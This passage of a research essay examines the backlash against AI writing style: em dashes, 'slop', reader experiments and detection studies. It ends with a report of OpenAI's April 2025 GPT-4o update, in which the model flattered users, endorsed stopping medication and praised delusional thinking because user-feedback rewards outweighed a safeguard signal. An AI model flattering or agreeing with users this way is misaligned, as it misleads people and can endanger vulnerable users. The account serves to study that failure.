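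On May 17, 2026, Nike posted a tribute on X to the tennis player Jannik Sinner, who had won six consecutive titles. It ended, "This isn't just history — it's his story in the making." Many users accused Nike of using AI. In a viral reply quoted in Creative Bloq's *Has the war on AI writing gone too far?* (2026), one user wrote, "they let a GPT AI-ism through on the main Nike page??" and added that marketing teams should be catching this sort of thing by now.

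Both Drucker and Creative Bloq present the dash as the offense. But the sentence also contains an "isn't just" contrast, another well-known marker, and there is no way to tell how people would have reacted to either one alone. Neither article establishes whether a chatbot wrote the post. That hardly seems to have mattered to the person who wrote the viral reply, who complained that a professional team had let a marker through. The same complaint would apply to a human copywriter who liked em dashes.

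### The cost to human writers

A single em dash is poor evidence against anyone, as Czuma's own figures show. Before ChatGPT, 4.23 percent of Discussion sections contained one, compared with 20.89 percent in early 2026. Suppose that chatbots caused the entire increase and that human habits stayed the same. Then

4.23 / 20.89 ≈ 0.20

so about one in five of the papers with an em dash would have had one anyway. Czuma warns that the measure describes a population of papers and cannot identify which of them involved AI. In essays, the inference is weaker still. At the average rate in Freeburg's human sample, a 1,000-word essay contains about three em dashes.

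Mezeklieva reviews reports of students and academics whose reputations suffered lasting damage after accusations of using AI, even when the accusers later withdrew the charge. According to the same review, some writers now add mistakes or simplify their prose on purpose, while university guidance tells instructors to be wary of work that is "atypically correct in grammar, usage, and editing".

Daniel John, the design editor of Creative Bloq, calls the em dash "collateral damage" and argues that critics of AI are inconsistent. They accept that image generators took their styles from artists, but hardly anybody says that chatbots took theirs from writers. He also points out that bad writing is much older than AI, so a clumsy sentence is weak evidence that AI wrote it. Some authors now print disclaimers in their books saying they used no AI, or put "Human Authored" on the cover, which John thinks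 may be more dystopian than AI itself.

Other writers refuse to change. Ocal doesn't use the em dash, but a colleague does and told him that AI was no reason to stop. Ocal says many writers are frustrated because they used the mark first and the machines copied them.

### When the wrong group takes up a habit

When people do give up the em dash, psychologists and sociolinguists call it identity signaling, which means choosing clothes, words or other habits partly for what others will infer from them about you. A habit loses its value as a signal when a group you don't want to be mistaken for adopts it, even if you like the habit as much as before.

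Jonah Berger and Chip Heath tested this in a field study published in 2008. They sold yellow charity wristbands to students in a Stanford dormitory, then sold the same wristbands in a neighboring dormitory whose residents had a reputation as geeks. About a third of the wearers in the first dormitory soon took theirs off. In a comparison dormitory across campus, where students had owned the wristbands for just as long but seldom met the geeks, only a few percent did. Boredom would have affected both dormitories, so it cannot explain the difference.

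A year later, Berger and Gaël Le Mens found that first names that became popular quickly also fell out of use quickly, based on more than a century of records from France and the United States. They also found that expectant parents were reluctant to choose fast-rising names because they expected them to be short-lived fads. The em dash is old, but its use has recently risen fast. If it follows the same pattern, people who care about how they come across in writing would be expected to start abandoning it about now.

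The comparison with names is limited because parents choose a name themselves, whereas a chatbot can put an em dash in a text without the user thinking about it. The mark could therefore stay common overall even if human writers stopped using it themselves, which is one possible reading of the medRxiv figures.

Identity signaling explains the reports of avoidance better than satiation does. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, who thinks that AI writing is "soulless", says in Axios' *AI is changing how we write and speak* that he now tries to keep em dashes out of his own work and second-guesses himself, wondering whether someone will think AI wrote it. He dislikes the quality of chatbot prose, but he avoids the dash because of what other people might suspect, and the mockery of Nike suggests that he isn't imagining their suspicion. A satiated writer would be tired of the dash itself,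 even in an old novel, and would have no reason to feel frustrated about losing it.

All of this evidence is anecdotal. The writers who talk to journalists about punctuation are unusually attached to it, and nobody seems to have asked a larger group of people who stopped using the em dash whether they still like it. A study could ask people to rate passages from novels published before 2022, some with their original em dashes and some with commas instead. If repeated exposure has made people dislike the em dash, heavy chatbot users should prefer the commas. If they only fear being mistaken for a machine, they should still enjoy em dashes in the novels, even if they avoid them in their own writing.

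### Editing against the machine

Avoiding a marker of AI style helps a writer look human only until the models drop it too. Human groups that use language to set themselves apart have the same problem when outsiders adopt their words. Speakers of Verlan, a French slang that reverses syllables, turned *arabe* into *beur*, and later reversed *beur* to get *rebeu*. Slang speakers can agree on new words among themselves, but a writer who wants to convince a skeptical stranger that she is human has to do it alone and stay within normal English.

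In her master's thesis at the University of Amsterdam, Mezeklieva tested whether people run out of ideas for making AI text look human. She recruited 105 native English speakers online and arranged them in 21 chains of five. Each chain began with a different news article of about 200 words, written by OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The first participant edited the article to make a professor more likely to believe that a human had written it. Each later participant tried to improve on the previous person's version.

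The participants were also competing with a model that appeared to learn. Each saw two samples of the AI's writing. The first participant in a chain saw unedited GPT-5.2 articles. Each later participant saw samples that GPT-5.2 had revised by imitating the previous person's edits and explanations. If one participant added contractions, the next might find contractions in the AI's writing and need a new idea. The model was never retrained, so the experiment simulated how future chatbots might absorb human tricks.

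After editing, participants explained each change and then answered yes or no when asked if their version read more convincingly as human than the one they had received. A yes counted as success, and a chain would end early if two people in a row said no, but all 21 chains reached the fifth participant. Only five of the 105 people said no, and three of those five had made no edits.

This finding is weaker than it seems because participants judged their own changes. Of the 102 who changed anything, 100 thought they had improved it, and no independent reader checked. The stopping rule was also very hard to trigger. If each person independently has a 5 percent chance of saying no, the chance that two neighbors both say no is 1 in 400. The 21 chains contain 84 pairs of neighbors, so all the chains would reach the end about four times in five. Three of the five negative answers came from the last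 participants in their chains, which could mean that ideas were running out, though the numbers are far too small to tell. Longer chains with outside judges would provide a better test.

The changes in the texts themselves don't depend on anyone's opinion. Mezeklieva measured lexical diversity, the variety of the vocabulary, with a score that amounts to

diversity = number of words / number of segments

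A segment ends when repeated words push the share of different words in it below 0.72. A text that keeps introducing new words has longer segments and a higher score. The score fell by about 10.4 points with each successive participant, or roughly 42 points between the first and the fifth. Sentence complexity didn't change measurably. Errors increased a little in the early rounds, but the trend was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

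Some articles started with scores above 250, more than their word counts. These texts ended before completing a single segment, so their scores are extrapolations. Diversity still declined when Mezeklieva combined all the texts from each round into one long text, where extrapolation is much less of a problem.

The decline is surprising because groups that want to sound different usually invent words, while these participants mostly made the vocabulary plainer. One said they had "simplified/changed words to seem more human written", and another reasoned that AI doesn't make simple typos. If many people followed the same instincts, trying to sound human would make writing more uniform.

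The thesis has only one design, with no comparison group that edited the articles for another purpose, such as clarity. Five rounds of ordinary editing by paid strangers might reduce the variety of a text too. The experiment does show that people can keep finding changes that seem more human to them. It is still unclear whether those changes would fool a professor, or whether the wish to look human caused the loss of vocabulary.

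### People who left the dashes in

Most people who use chatbots are not trying to prove they are human. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) studied writing in which sounding like oneself matters a great deal, such as wedding vows and apology letters. Their 81 participants wrote some texts alone. For others, they edited a draft by an OpenAI model until it matched their own style.

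The AI drafts contained 254 em dashes, and the participants removed only 23 percent of them. They were even less likely to remove signs of AI writing that aren't widely known. "Exploring", "guiding" and "understanding" each appeared about 15 to 30 times in the drafts, and participants deleted each word twice. They added many contractions, and some cut flowery phrases. One person replaced "an amazing spirit, one whose generosity knew no bounds" with "an amazing man". According to a model that measures writing style, the edited texts were still closer to AI prose than to what the participants wrote alone. The participants either didn't notice the difference or didn't mind it, since they rated the edited texts and their own writing as equally true to their style.

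The experience also made them more willing to use AI for personal writing. For such texts in future, 58 said they would prefer to edit an AI draft, 20 to write alone and 3 to use the draft as it was. They spent well over an hour on the study, much of it reading and reworking machine prose, and became more favorable to it. This is some evidence against the expectation that the backlash will keep people away from AI style.

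Still, the setting removed most of the pressure that makes people avoid the em dash. Baumler and colleagues asked participants to invent details, and no real recipient would read the results and suspect the writer of using a chatbot. The low removal rate therefore fits identity signaling reasonably well, but it would also fit if most people have never heard that em dashes can suggest chatbot use. A version in which participants had to send their letters could separate the two explanations.

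Willingness to use AI also doesn't prove an acquired preference for its style. Participants found editing AI drafts less effortful than writing alone, and those who wanted to keep doing it ranked efficiency and reliability higher among their reasons than the others did. Those who preferred to write alone gave more weight to originality and complained that the drafts were clichéd, but they were no more likely than the others to cite the work of fixing the style. The researchers also excluded anyone who never edited a draft, which may have removed some of the people who were happiest with unedited AI prose.

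## "Slop": do readers dislike the prose or its source?

People dismiss a whole text as "slop" because they find it badly written or think a machine produced it, so we can't tell from the word alone whether they dislike the prose or its source. Experiments can separate the two by hiding who or what wrote a text, or by falsely labeling its source.

### How the word spread

"Slop" had a fairly narrow meaning at first. In *Slop is the new name for unwanted AI-generated content*, Simon Willison (2024), a programmer who recommends language models for personal productivity, welcomed the word as a counterpart to "spam". He thought it rude to share machine-made content without reviewing it first, but added that "not all AI-generated content is slop". On this definition, a carefully checked report could be full of markers of AI style and still not be slop. When the Guardian wrote about the word later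 in May 2024, Willison hoped that naming the behavior would help people see that it was bad, as the word "spam" had done for junk email.

The meaning soon widened. *Slop* (Bach, 2024), a June 2024 post to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, quoted a New York Times article that applied the word to any "shoddy or unwanted" AI content. Its examples included Google's suggestion that glue would keep cheese on a pizza, and cheap digital books that are almost the one the customer was looking for. "AI slop" was a nominee for the society's 2024 word of the year. A year later "slop" won without the "AI", which people now often took for granted, according to the American Name Society's *"Slop" is the American Dialect Society's 2025 Word of the Year*. The voters also noted that people were attaching "slop" to other words to describe anything of little value produced in bulk.

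Merriam-Webster, the Economist and Australia's Macquarie Dictionary chose "slop" as their word of the year for 2025, according to Ellii's *Words of the Year 2025*. Merriam-Webster's *2025 Word of the Year* (2025) defines slop by both its quality and its source, as "digital content of low quality" that people make with AI, usually in large amounts. Merriam-Webster's president put more weight on the source. He called "slop" almost a defiant word and told the Associated Press that people "want things that are real" (quoted in Deseret News, 2025).

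These choices show that the word was popular, but they are poor evidence of what readers think of AI prose. Most of Merriam-Webster's examples are videos, images and fake news, and only the junk books and the "workslop" reports that waste colleagues' time are mainly text. The editors also write that "people found it annoying, and people ate it up", so people who call something slop may still enjoy it.

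Some critics have since stretched "slop" to cover anything in AI style. They call an article slop because of its "not X, but Y" contrasts even when they believe the ideas are valuable and the author's own. A few readers report the same reaction to magazine articles written before chatbots existed. Their reaction must therefore come from the prose, though the prose may bother them only because it now reminds them of a machine.

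### What surveys show about hostility

Pew Research Center (2026) has asked American adults since 2021 whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both.

| Survey | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
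| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Concern rose by 14 points between December 2022 and the summer of 2023, before "delve", the em dash or "slop" had a bad reputation, and has since stayed within two points of that level. If people had grown steadily more hostile to AI as they read more of its prose, we might expect concern to have kept rising. But the question covers everything from jobs to medicine, so the answers could easily fail to show a growing distaste for chatbot writing.

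Young adults' views of AI changed more than older adults' views. Among Americans under 30, the share more concerned than excited rose from 31 percent in 2021 to 55 percent in 2026, and the share more excited than concerned fell from 25 to 11 percent, according to TechRadar's *Over half of Americans are concerned about AI in daily life* (2026). Young people use chatbots more than older people do, so the change could mean that exposure breeds hostility, but it could equally reflect worries about finding a first job.

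Attitudes to AI in news are a little closer to the question of style. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) repeated a 2024 survey in the same six countries. Between the two surveys, the share of people who had ever used an AI system rose by 21 points to 61 percent, according to *What the public wants*, a digest of the findings for newsrooms. Yet only 12 percent felt comfortable with news made entirely by AI, compared with 62 percent for news made entirely by people. Both figures come from a single year, so they don't show whether the gap has grown. The gap also reflects fears about accuracy, which have little to do with wording.

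None of these surveys compares heavy users with everyone else, even though chatbot use varies widely in the United States. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that 24 percent of adults used chatbots daily in February 2026 and 51 percent didn't use them at all. Smaller studies suggest that people who are more familiar with AI are more tolerant of its use in writing. *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues, 2026) reviews research in which people who knew AI well saw using it to write as practical, while people who knew less about it were more likely to see laziness or incompetence.

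This correlation can't show what exposure does, because people decide for themselves how much to use a chatbot. For example, ten people might start with scores from 1 to 10 for how much they like chatbot prose. If each loses one point after a year of using a chatbot, and anyone who ends up below 5 quits, the five who remain average 7 and the five who quit average 2. A survey would then show that users like the prose far more than former users do, even though using a chatbot lowered everyone's score. The correlation could also mislead in the opposite direction if employers make reluctant people use chatbots all day.

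Researchers must control exposure or follow the same people over time to learn what it does, as in the trials that tracked chatbot users for several weeks. The reading experiments control only what readers know about a text's author, which is enough to test whether the dislike depends on the source.

### What readers choose when nobody names the author

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared literary prose by chatbots with prose by skilled writers trained in Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programs in creative writing. Both wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of a famous author, such as Margaret Atwood or Salman Rushdie. Readers saw one human and one AI passage in random order, without labels, and chose the better written. In a separate comparison, they chose the one closer to the famous author's style.

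The 28 expert readers had MFA training and had written the human passages, but they never judged their own. The other 516 readers were college-educated people recruited online.

Chakrabarty and colleagues also tested two ways of generating prose with AI. In the first, they gave ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini instructions and a few examples, which is close to what an ordinary user does. In the second, they fine-tuned ChatGPT, training it further on the complete works of the author it would imitate.

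They report the results as odds ratios. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so a probability of 75 percent gives odds of 3. An odds ratio divides one set of odds by another. Here it is the odds that readers choose the AI passage divided by the odds that they choose the human one, so 1 means no preference and anything below 1 favors the human. Choosing one passage means rejecting the other, so if p is the probability of choosing the AI passage,

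odds ratio = [p / (1 − p)] / [(1 − p) / p] = (p / (1 − p))²

Squaring the odds makes preferences look larger than they are. By the formula, an odds ratio of 0.13 means that readers chose the AI passage slightly more than one time in four (27 percent), not about one time in nine, as the ratio might suggest. The formula also reproduces the probabilities that Chakrabarty and colleagues publish for the fine-tuned model.

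| Readers | How the AI passage was made | Odds ratio for quality | Chance of choosing AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| MFA-trained | Prompting | 0.13 | 27% |
| General | Prompting | 1.82 | 57% |
| MFA-trained | Fine-tuning | 1.87 | 58% |
| General | Fine-tuning | 5.42 | 70% |

General readers thus liked ordinary chatbot prose slightly better than the work of trained writers, while experts clearly preferred the human passages. Fine-tuning reversed the experts' preference and strengthened that of the general readers. But the general readers hardly agreed with one another about individual passages. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.08 for the quality of the prompted passages, compared with 0.41 for the experts. Their preference for AI looks like a small average difference across many readers rather than a firm taste that each reader holds.

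The change among the experts is harder to interpret. Chakrabarty and colleagues ran every passage through Pangram, a program that estimates the likelihood that a machine wrote a text. It identified 97 percent of the prompted passages but only 3 percent of the fine-tuned ones. The experts' odds of choosing a prompted passage for its quality were about one-seventh as high at the highest Pangram score as at the lowest. This penalty mostly disappeared after fine-tuning. General readers didn't penalize passages that Pangram could detect.

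The link between Pangram's scores and the experts' choices does not show that the experts disliked the prompted passages because they could tell a machine had written them. Pangram flagged nearly all the prompted AI passages and none of the human ones, so the link mostly repeats the finding that the experts preferred the human passages. Chakrabarty and colleagues also did not measure whether the readers themselves could tell which passages were AI-written.

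Measurable features of style, especially the density of clichés, accounted for about 16 percent of the penalty. The rest could come from faults the researchers didn't measure, or from experts who recognized AI style and held it against the author. Fine-tuning would help in both cases, because it both improves the prose and disguises its source. The experiment does show that the experts didn't object to machine writing itself when nothing in the text or on the label revealed its source.

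Readers in other blind tests agreed with the general readers. Hindustan Times' *AI often makes writing worse. (Even if it makes it better)* describes one in which researchers at Villanova University gave people two short stories, and the participants rated the AI story as better and more absorbing. Two stories is a very small sample, but a much larger study of everyday prose found something similar.

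In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg et al., 2026), 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs about political issues. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then produced another version from each writer's notes or draft, which the writer could edit until it expressed their opinion. The writers edited 23 percent of the AI versions and preferred the AI version to their own paragraph in 63 percent of cases. The researchers then had another 10,017 people rate the paragraphs, without mentioning AI to them.

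On a scale from 0 to 100, these readers rated the AI-assisted paragraphs 9.5 points higher for clarity and 23.4 points higher for informativeness. They also thought the writers were friendlier, more confident and much better educated, but more extreme in their politics. Most of the writers said they would not want to seem more extreme.

Part of the advantage came from content. When the chatbot received only a writer's level of agreement, it had to supply the arguments itself, and readers' ratings of the AI and human paragraphs differed by an average of 10.5 points across twenty scales. When it rewrote the writer's full paragraph, the average difference was 4.8 points. Wording alone therefore seems to change impressions, though even a rewrite can add or drop an argument.

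In June 2026, Röttger and colleagues tested whether readers would act on these impressions when money was at stake. Each of 802 new readers received 20 pence and could send any part of it to the writer of a paragraph. The writer would get three times that amount and could return some of it, so sending money made sense only if the reader trusted the writer. Readers sent 1.56 pence more when AI had helped to write the paragraph. The difference was 2.49 pence for the AI versions that most changed readers' impressions of the writer and 0.58 pence for those that changed them least.

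By then "slop" had been a word of the year for six months, yet readers who weren't thinking about machines still trusted the machine's prose more. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the public has grown sick of AI style. However, each reader saw only a few paragraphs, by different authors. Röttger and colleagues point out that polished writing may lose its value as a sign of competence once employers and teachers know that anyone can produce it. Readers who have learned this would no longer assume that the writer is educated, and the advantage could shrink even if nobody tired of the style.

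Scientific prose shows the gap between what people choose and what they say even more directly. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, Miletić and Falk (2026) had GPT-3.5 improve passages from papers published in 2022, mostly from the introductions, using the kind of instructions researchers commonly use. Twenty researchers in language technology compared the originals with the revisions. On a scale from −2 (favoring the revision) to 2 (favoring the human original), ratings averaged −0.44 for clarity and −0.25 for excitement. The preference for the revision was much weaker for authenticity, at −0.12, and for trustworthiness it was too small to distinguish reliably from no preference.

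Miletić and Falk then interviewed five of the researchers, who were generally negative about machine writing. Most of the five had guessed which passage in a pair came from a model, but they weren't very sure and were often wrong. It seems people can dislike machine writing on principle and choose it in practice. But Miletić and Falk compare what five people said with what all twenty chose, and the five may have preferred the human passages more often than their colleagues did. The pilot study is also small, with two judgments for each pair, and the revisions came from an old model polishing human work.

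The researchers and the MFA-trained readers were both experts in their fields, but they reached opposite verdicts on prompted AI prose. Genre probably explains some of the difference, since clichés spoil an imitation of Rushdie but do little harm to the introduction of a technical paper. The claim that readers dislike AI prose is too general for either group.

### The same text under another name

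If people object partly to the source, changing the label should change their opinion of the same words. In *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2026) tested this with the French writer Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that retells one trivial incident on a bus in 99 styles. They took thirty of the retellings, in English translation, and had GPT-4 write a version of each. Then 556 people compared the pairs and picked the version that better matched the intended style, such as a dream or a sonnet.

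Some participants saw no author labels, some saw correct labels, and some saw swapped labels. Each participant was in only one condition, so none could notice that the labels varied.

| Labels | Share choosing GPT-4's version |
|---|---|
| None | 55.3% |
| True | 47.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% |

The wording was the same in all three conditions, so the 13.7-point difference between swapped and true labels must come from what readers believed about the author. This is good evidence of source stigma. It is also evidence that the stigma has limits, because readers who knew which version was GPT-4's still chose it almost half the time.

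The labels changed the standing of both versions at once, so the experiment can't separate dislike of machines from respect for people. The human label also named Queneau, a celebrated author, so part of the shift may reflect respect for him in particular. To address this second problem, Haverals and Martin repeated the test with the neutral labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored" and got a similar shift. But they ran the repeat only on AI models, which had already reacted to the original labels far more strongly than people did, with a difference of 34.3 points. Haverals and Martin suggest that the models may have learned this bias from human writing, but the repeat doesn't establish how people would respond to neutral labels.

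Nakano and colleagues showed 261 people in Japan a set of texts, including letters, news reports and stories, and asked for their impressions of the author. They then told the readers that AI had written a certain share of each text, anywhere from 0 to 100 percent, highlighted the sentences in question and asked again. The stated share was almost always false, because GPT-4o had written every text in full and the researchers had only translated and lightly corrected them.

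The more AI readers thought a text contained, the less trustworthy, caring, competent and likable they found its author. Ratings of trust and warmth fell most for personal letters to friends, while ratings of competence fell less for these letters than for factual texts. Because the researchers randomly assigned the percentage of AI content they told readers each text contained, differences in the prose can't explain this pattern. Some of the decline may come from the procedure, since asking people the same questions again right after telling them about the AI use suggests that their answers should change.

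Of 929 usable comments from readers, about 57 percent gave reasons for a worse opinion. The most common reason, given in 144 comments, was doubt about the author's knowledge and credibility, but readers complained about the style in 132. One said that the text now felt "more mechanical", although it had not changed since the first reading. When the researchers told readers that no AI was involved, some thanked the author for honesty and skill, and one praised the sincerity of a report written entirely by GPT-4o.

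These comments make it risky to take complaints about AI prose at face value. A reader who calls a text wooden or soulless may have noticed nothing wrong with the sentences until she learned that AI wrote them, even if she sincerely believes she is describing the prose. The same applies to people who explain online why something is slop.

Other readers in the study disliked what using AI revealed about the sender. They wrote 103 comments about laziness or a lack of personal effort, and 82 about occasions when they thought nobody should use AI. One said that even a little AI in an apology letter would make them question its sincerity. In Hindustan Times, Colleen Kirk, a professor at the New York Institute of Technology, also distinguishes routine messages from personal ones. Few people care if a company announces a new parking policy with AI, she says, but if the policy causes trouble and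 the company uses AI to apologize, it risks provoking "moral disgust".

This dislike is partly stigma against the source and partly an inference that the person who sent the letter is insincere. When a chatbot answers a user's own question, the user has asked for the text and there is no such sender. Someone could therefore enjoy AI style in a chatbot's window and resent it in an email from a friend. Willison's original complaint about slop had the same basis, since he objected to what people did with the text and was happy to use the tools himself.

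### From exposure to recognition to dislike

These results suggest that heavy exposure could breed dislike even if readers never tire of the style itself. People who read a lot of chatbot prose learn to recognize it, and then dislike it because of its source. Readers with less experience don't recognize it and continue to prefer the smoother text. This would explain why the backlash is loud among writers and editors but hard to find in blind tests with the general public. Researchers have tested parts of this explanation, but not the whole.

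The best evidence that people with more chatbot experience are better at recognizing AI writing comes from *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025). The researchers hired nine freelancers to judge whether magazine and newspaper articles were written by a person or a machine. Every human article had an AI counterpart with the same title and about the same length. Five of the freelancers often used chatbots for writing and editing, while the other four used them rarely, never or only for tasks other than writing.

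On the first 60 articles, the four inexperienced readers flagged 56.7 percent of the AI articles as machine-written, but they also flagged about half of the human ones. The frequent users flagged 92.7 percent of the AI articles and 3.3 percent of the human ones. The inexperienced readers were nearly as confident, averaging 4.03 out of 5 compared with 4.39 for the frequent users.

The five frequent users judged 300 articles in all, and their majority vote was wrong only once. Russell and colleagues gave them no training and never told them which answers were right. They remained accurate when the researchers had a model paraphrase the AI articles or told it to make its writing seem human. They also did well on articles by o1-pro, a model OpenAI released during the study, although one of the five caught only 17 percent of them.

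In their explanations, the frequent users most often cited words that chatbots overuse, such as "vibrant" and "crucial", followed by formulaic sentences and vaguely optimistic endings. The inexperienced readers suspected any fancy word, and some took correct grammar as a sign of a human author, although people make more mistakes than the models do. Some of what the frequent users had learned applied to only one company's product. One who relied heavily on vocabulary and had never used Claude wrongly flagged 30 percent of the human articles as AI-generated in the round that included Claude's writing.

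This comparison can't prove that exposure produced the skill. The five frequent users worked with text for a living, or nearly so, and might have been unusually good at noticing style before they used ChatGPT. Russell and colleagues also looked for people like their best early performer when they recruited the rest. Still, a person would probably need to read a good deal of chatbot prose, or a list of its markers, to know that chatbots overuse "testament".

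Haverals and Martin, and Nakano and colleagues, tested the effect of believing in a machine author more rigorously, by assigning that belief at random. But being told by a label differs from recognizing AI writing oneself. A reader who works out that a friend's letter came from ChatGPT may feel deceived, which could make her angrier than disclosure would. She also can't be certain, though, and doubt may make her more lenient. Russell and colleagues didn't ask their readers which articles they liked.

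No study here gave some people more chatbot prose than others and then measured both how well they recognized it and what they thought of it. Studies of the separate steps between exposure and dislike even seem to conflict. In the Japanese experiment, readers with higher AI literacy (self-rated skill at using AI, noticing it or resisting its influence) reacted less negatively to the disclosure and were sometimes appreciative. If experience makes people more tolerant of machine writing, recognizing it might not lower their opinion of it much.

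A rough calculation shows that tolerance may not be enough to protect it. Suppose that a reader marks down every text that she believes a machine wrote by some amount d. When nobody labels the texts, AI writing then loses to human writing by an average of

penalty = (share of AI texts she flags − share of human texts she flags) × d

The difference in brackets was about 0.89 for the frequent users and no more than 0.05 for the inexperienced readers, who suspected human and machine articles of being AI-written almost equally often. The penalty would be the same in both groups only if the frequent users minded machine authorship roughly one-twentieth as much. Someone who uses chatbots every day could therefore mind machine authorship far less than an inexperienced reader and still mark down AI prose more in a blind comparison, because she can tell which text is AI-written.

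The freelancers' job was to look for signs of AI, so these figures overstate how often anyone recognizes AI prose in ordinary reading. The calculation also shows that inexperienced readers who dislike AI writing and look for it will mark down human authors nearly as often as chatbots.

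## The flattering ChatGPT update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, in a way that made one element of AI style, flattery, much stronger. The update reached hundreds of millions of people within about two days. The model praised users and agreed with them so readily that many complained, and OpenAI withdrew the update the following week. The episode shows how people respond to a sudden increase in chatbot flattery, although OpenAI's accounts of it include no figures from its own tests.

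### Release and withdrawal

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Sam Altman announced on X that it had "improved both intelligence and personality". By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, its engineers changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the damage. On Monday, April 28, they began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

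Some users had been complaining for weeks. The Hustle's *Sycophancy is making bots too nice* traces the first complaints to March. Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT's 'Annoying' Personality Is About to Change, According to CEO Sam Altman* (2025) quotes an April 18 post, from a week before the update, that calls ChatGPT "the biggest suckup I've ever met".

The rollback did not remove all of the flattery. OpenAI described the restored version as more balanced, but it dated from late March, when people were already complaining. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that Altman had described "the last couple of" updates as "too sycophant-y and annoying", and that the restored version was one of them. OpenAI kept it because an older version would have lacked recent gains in math, science and coding.

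### How user feedback outweighed the safeguard

When OpenAI trains a chatbot by reinforcement learning, it combines several weighted reward signals, which measure, for example, whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI says this signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but that user feedback can favor agreeable answers. The company believes that the update's changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

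A simplified version of the calculation shows how a small change of weight can have a large effect. Let P be an answer's score on the primary signal, U its score from user feedback and w the weight of user feedback:

total reward = (1 − w) · P + w · U

Suppose that adding an undeserved compliment lowers P by 1 point and raises U by 3. The compliment then changes the total reward by

−(1 − w) + 3w = 4w − 1

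Training discourages the compliment if w is below 0.25 and encourages it if w is higher. Raising w from 0.2 to 0.3 changes the effect of the compliment from −0.2 to +0.2. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a chatbot can become much more flattering when its developer gives users' liking for compliments more weight, even if that liking hasn't changed.

OpenAI only partly blamed the buttons. The update also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of earlier conversations, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the employees who investigated reached a more definite conclusion, that they had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. It is less clear how new this kind of training was. Willison (2025) was surprised that OpenAI seemed to be using the buttons this way for the first time after years of collecting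 the data, but the company's first post about the rollback describes such feedback as a normal part of training.

In that post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It described the resulting answers as "overly supportive but disingenuous". A thumbs-up records how someone feels just after reading an answer. A user may click it because ChatGPT complimented their plan, and learn only later that the plan was poor or that ChatGPT compliments everyone.

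Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran its standard evaluations, which use prepared sets of questions. The results generally looked good, but none of the evaluations it used to approve a release measured sycophancy. The company also ran A/B tests, in which it gave the new version to a small share of users and compared their ratings and usage with those of other users. Those who received the new version seemed to like it. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred this version's answers and were more likely to come back daily.

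Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but the company released it anyway because users had responded favorably. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Willison thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was to trust automated evaluations and A/B tests over the testers.

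The disagreement resembles the one over literary prose, where trained writers rejected chatbot passages that general readers slightly preferred. OpenAI's testers spend much of their time judging chatbot answers, so they may have noticed excessive praise sooner than ordinary users. But they also knew the company's written rules for the model, which discourage sycophancy, and those rules may have influenced their verdict as much as their experience did.

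### Tasteless praise and dangerous agreement

Much of the public ridicule was about ChatGPT's undeserved praise for absurd ideas. One user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". VentureBeat (2025) describes a Reddit user who proposed selling excrement on a stick as a gag gift. ChatGPT called the idea genius and "viral gold" and suggested investing $30,000.

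Other users reported that ChatGPT endorsed dangerous plans and beliefs. Axios' *AI sycophancy* quotes a reply to people who said they had stopped taking their medication: "I am so proud of you. And — I honor your journey." VentureBeat mentions a user who pretended to have paranoid delusions and was praised for thinking clearly, and another who said the model had openly endorsed ideas related to terrorism. OpenAI acknowledged that, besides flattering people, the update had fueled anger and urged impulsive actions.

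Only the complaints about tasteless praise are clearly about style. A reader can find "viral gold" grating even when the rest of the answer gives sound advice. Encouraging a patient to stop taking medication would be just as dangerous in dry prose, and someone who shared that reply out of concern for patients might not have minded ChatGPT's usual manner. Fewer people therefore disliked flattery in itself than the backlash suggests, but we don't know how many fewer because the reports don't count each kind of complaint.

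In a Reddit Q&A just after the rollback, Joanne Jang, OpenAI's head of model behavior, said that some people had found the update's outgoing, emoji-filled personality creative and even inspiring, especially for brainstorming and design. Others found it off-putting.

### A sudden revolt against a version that users had liked

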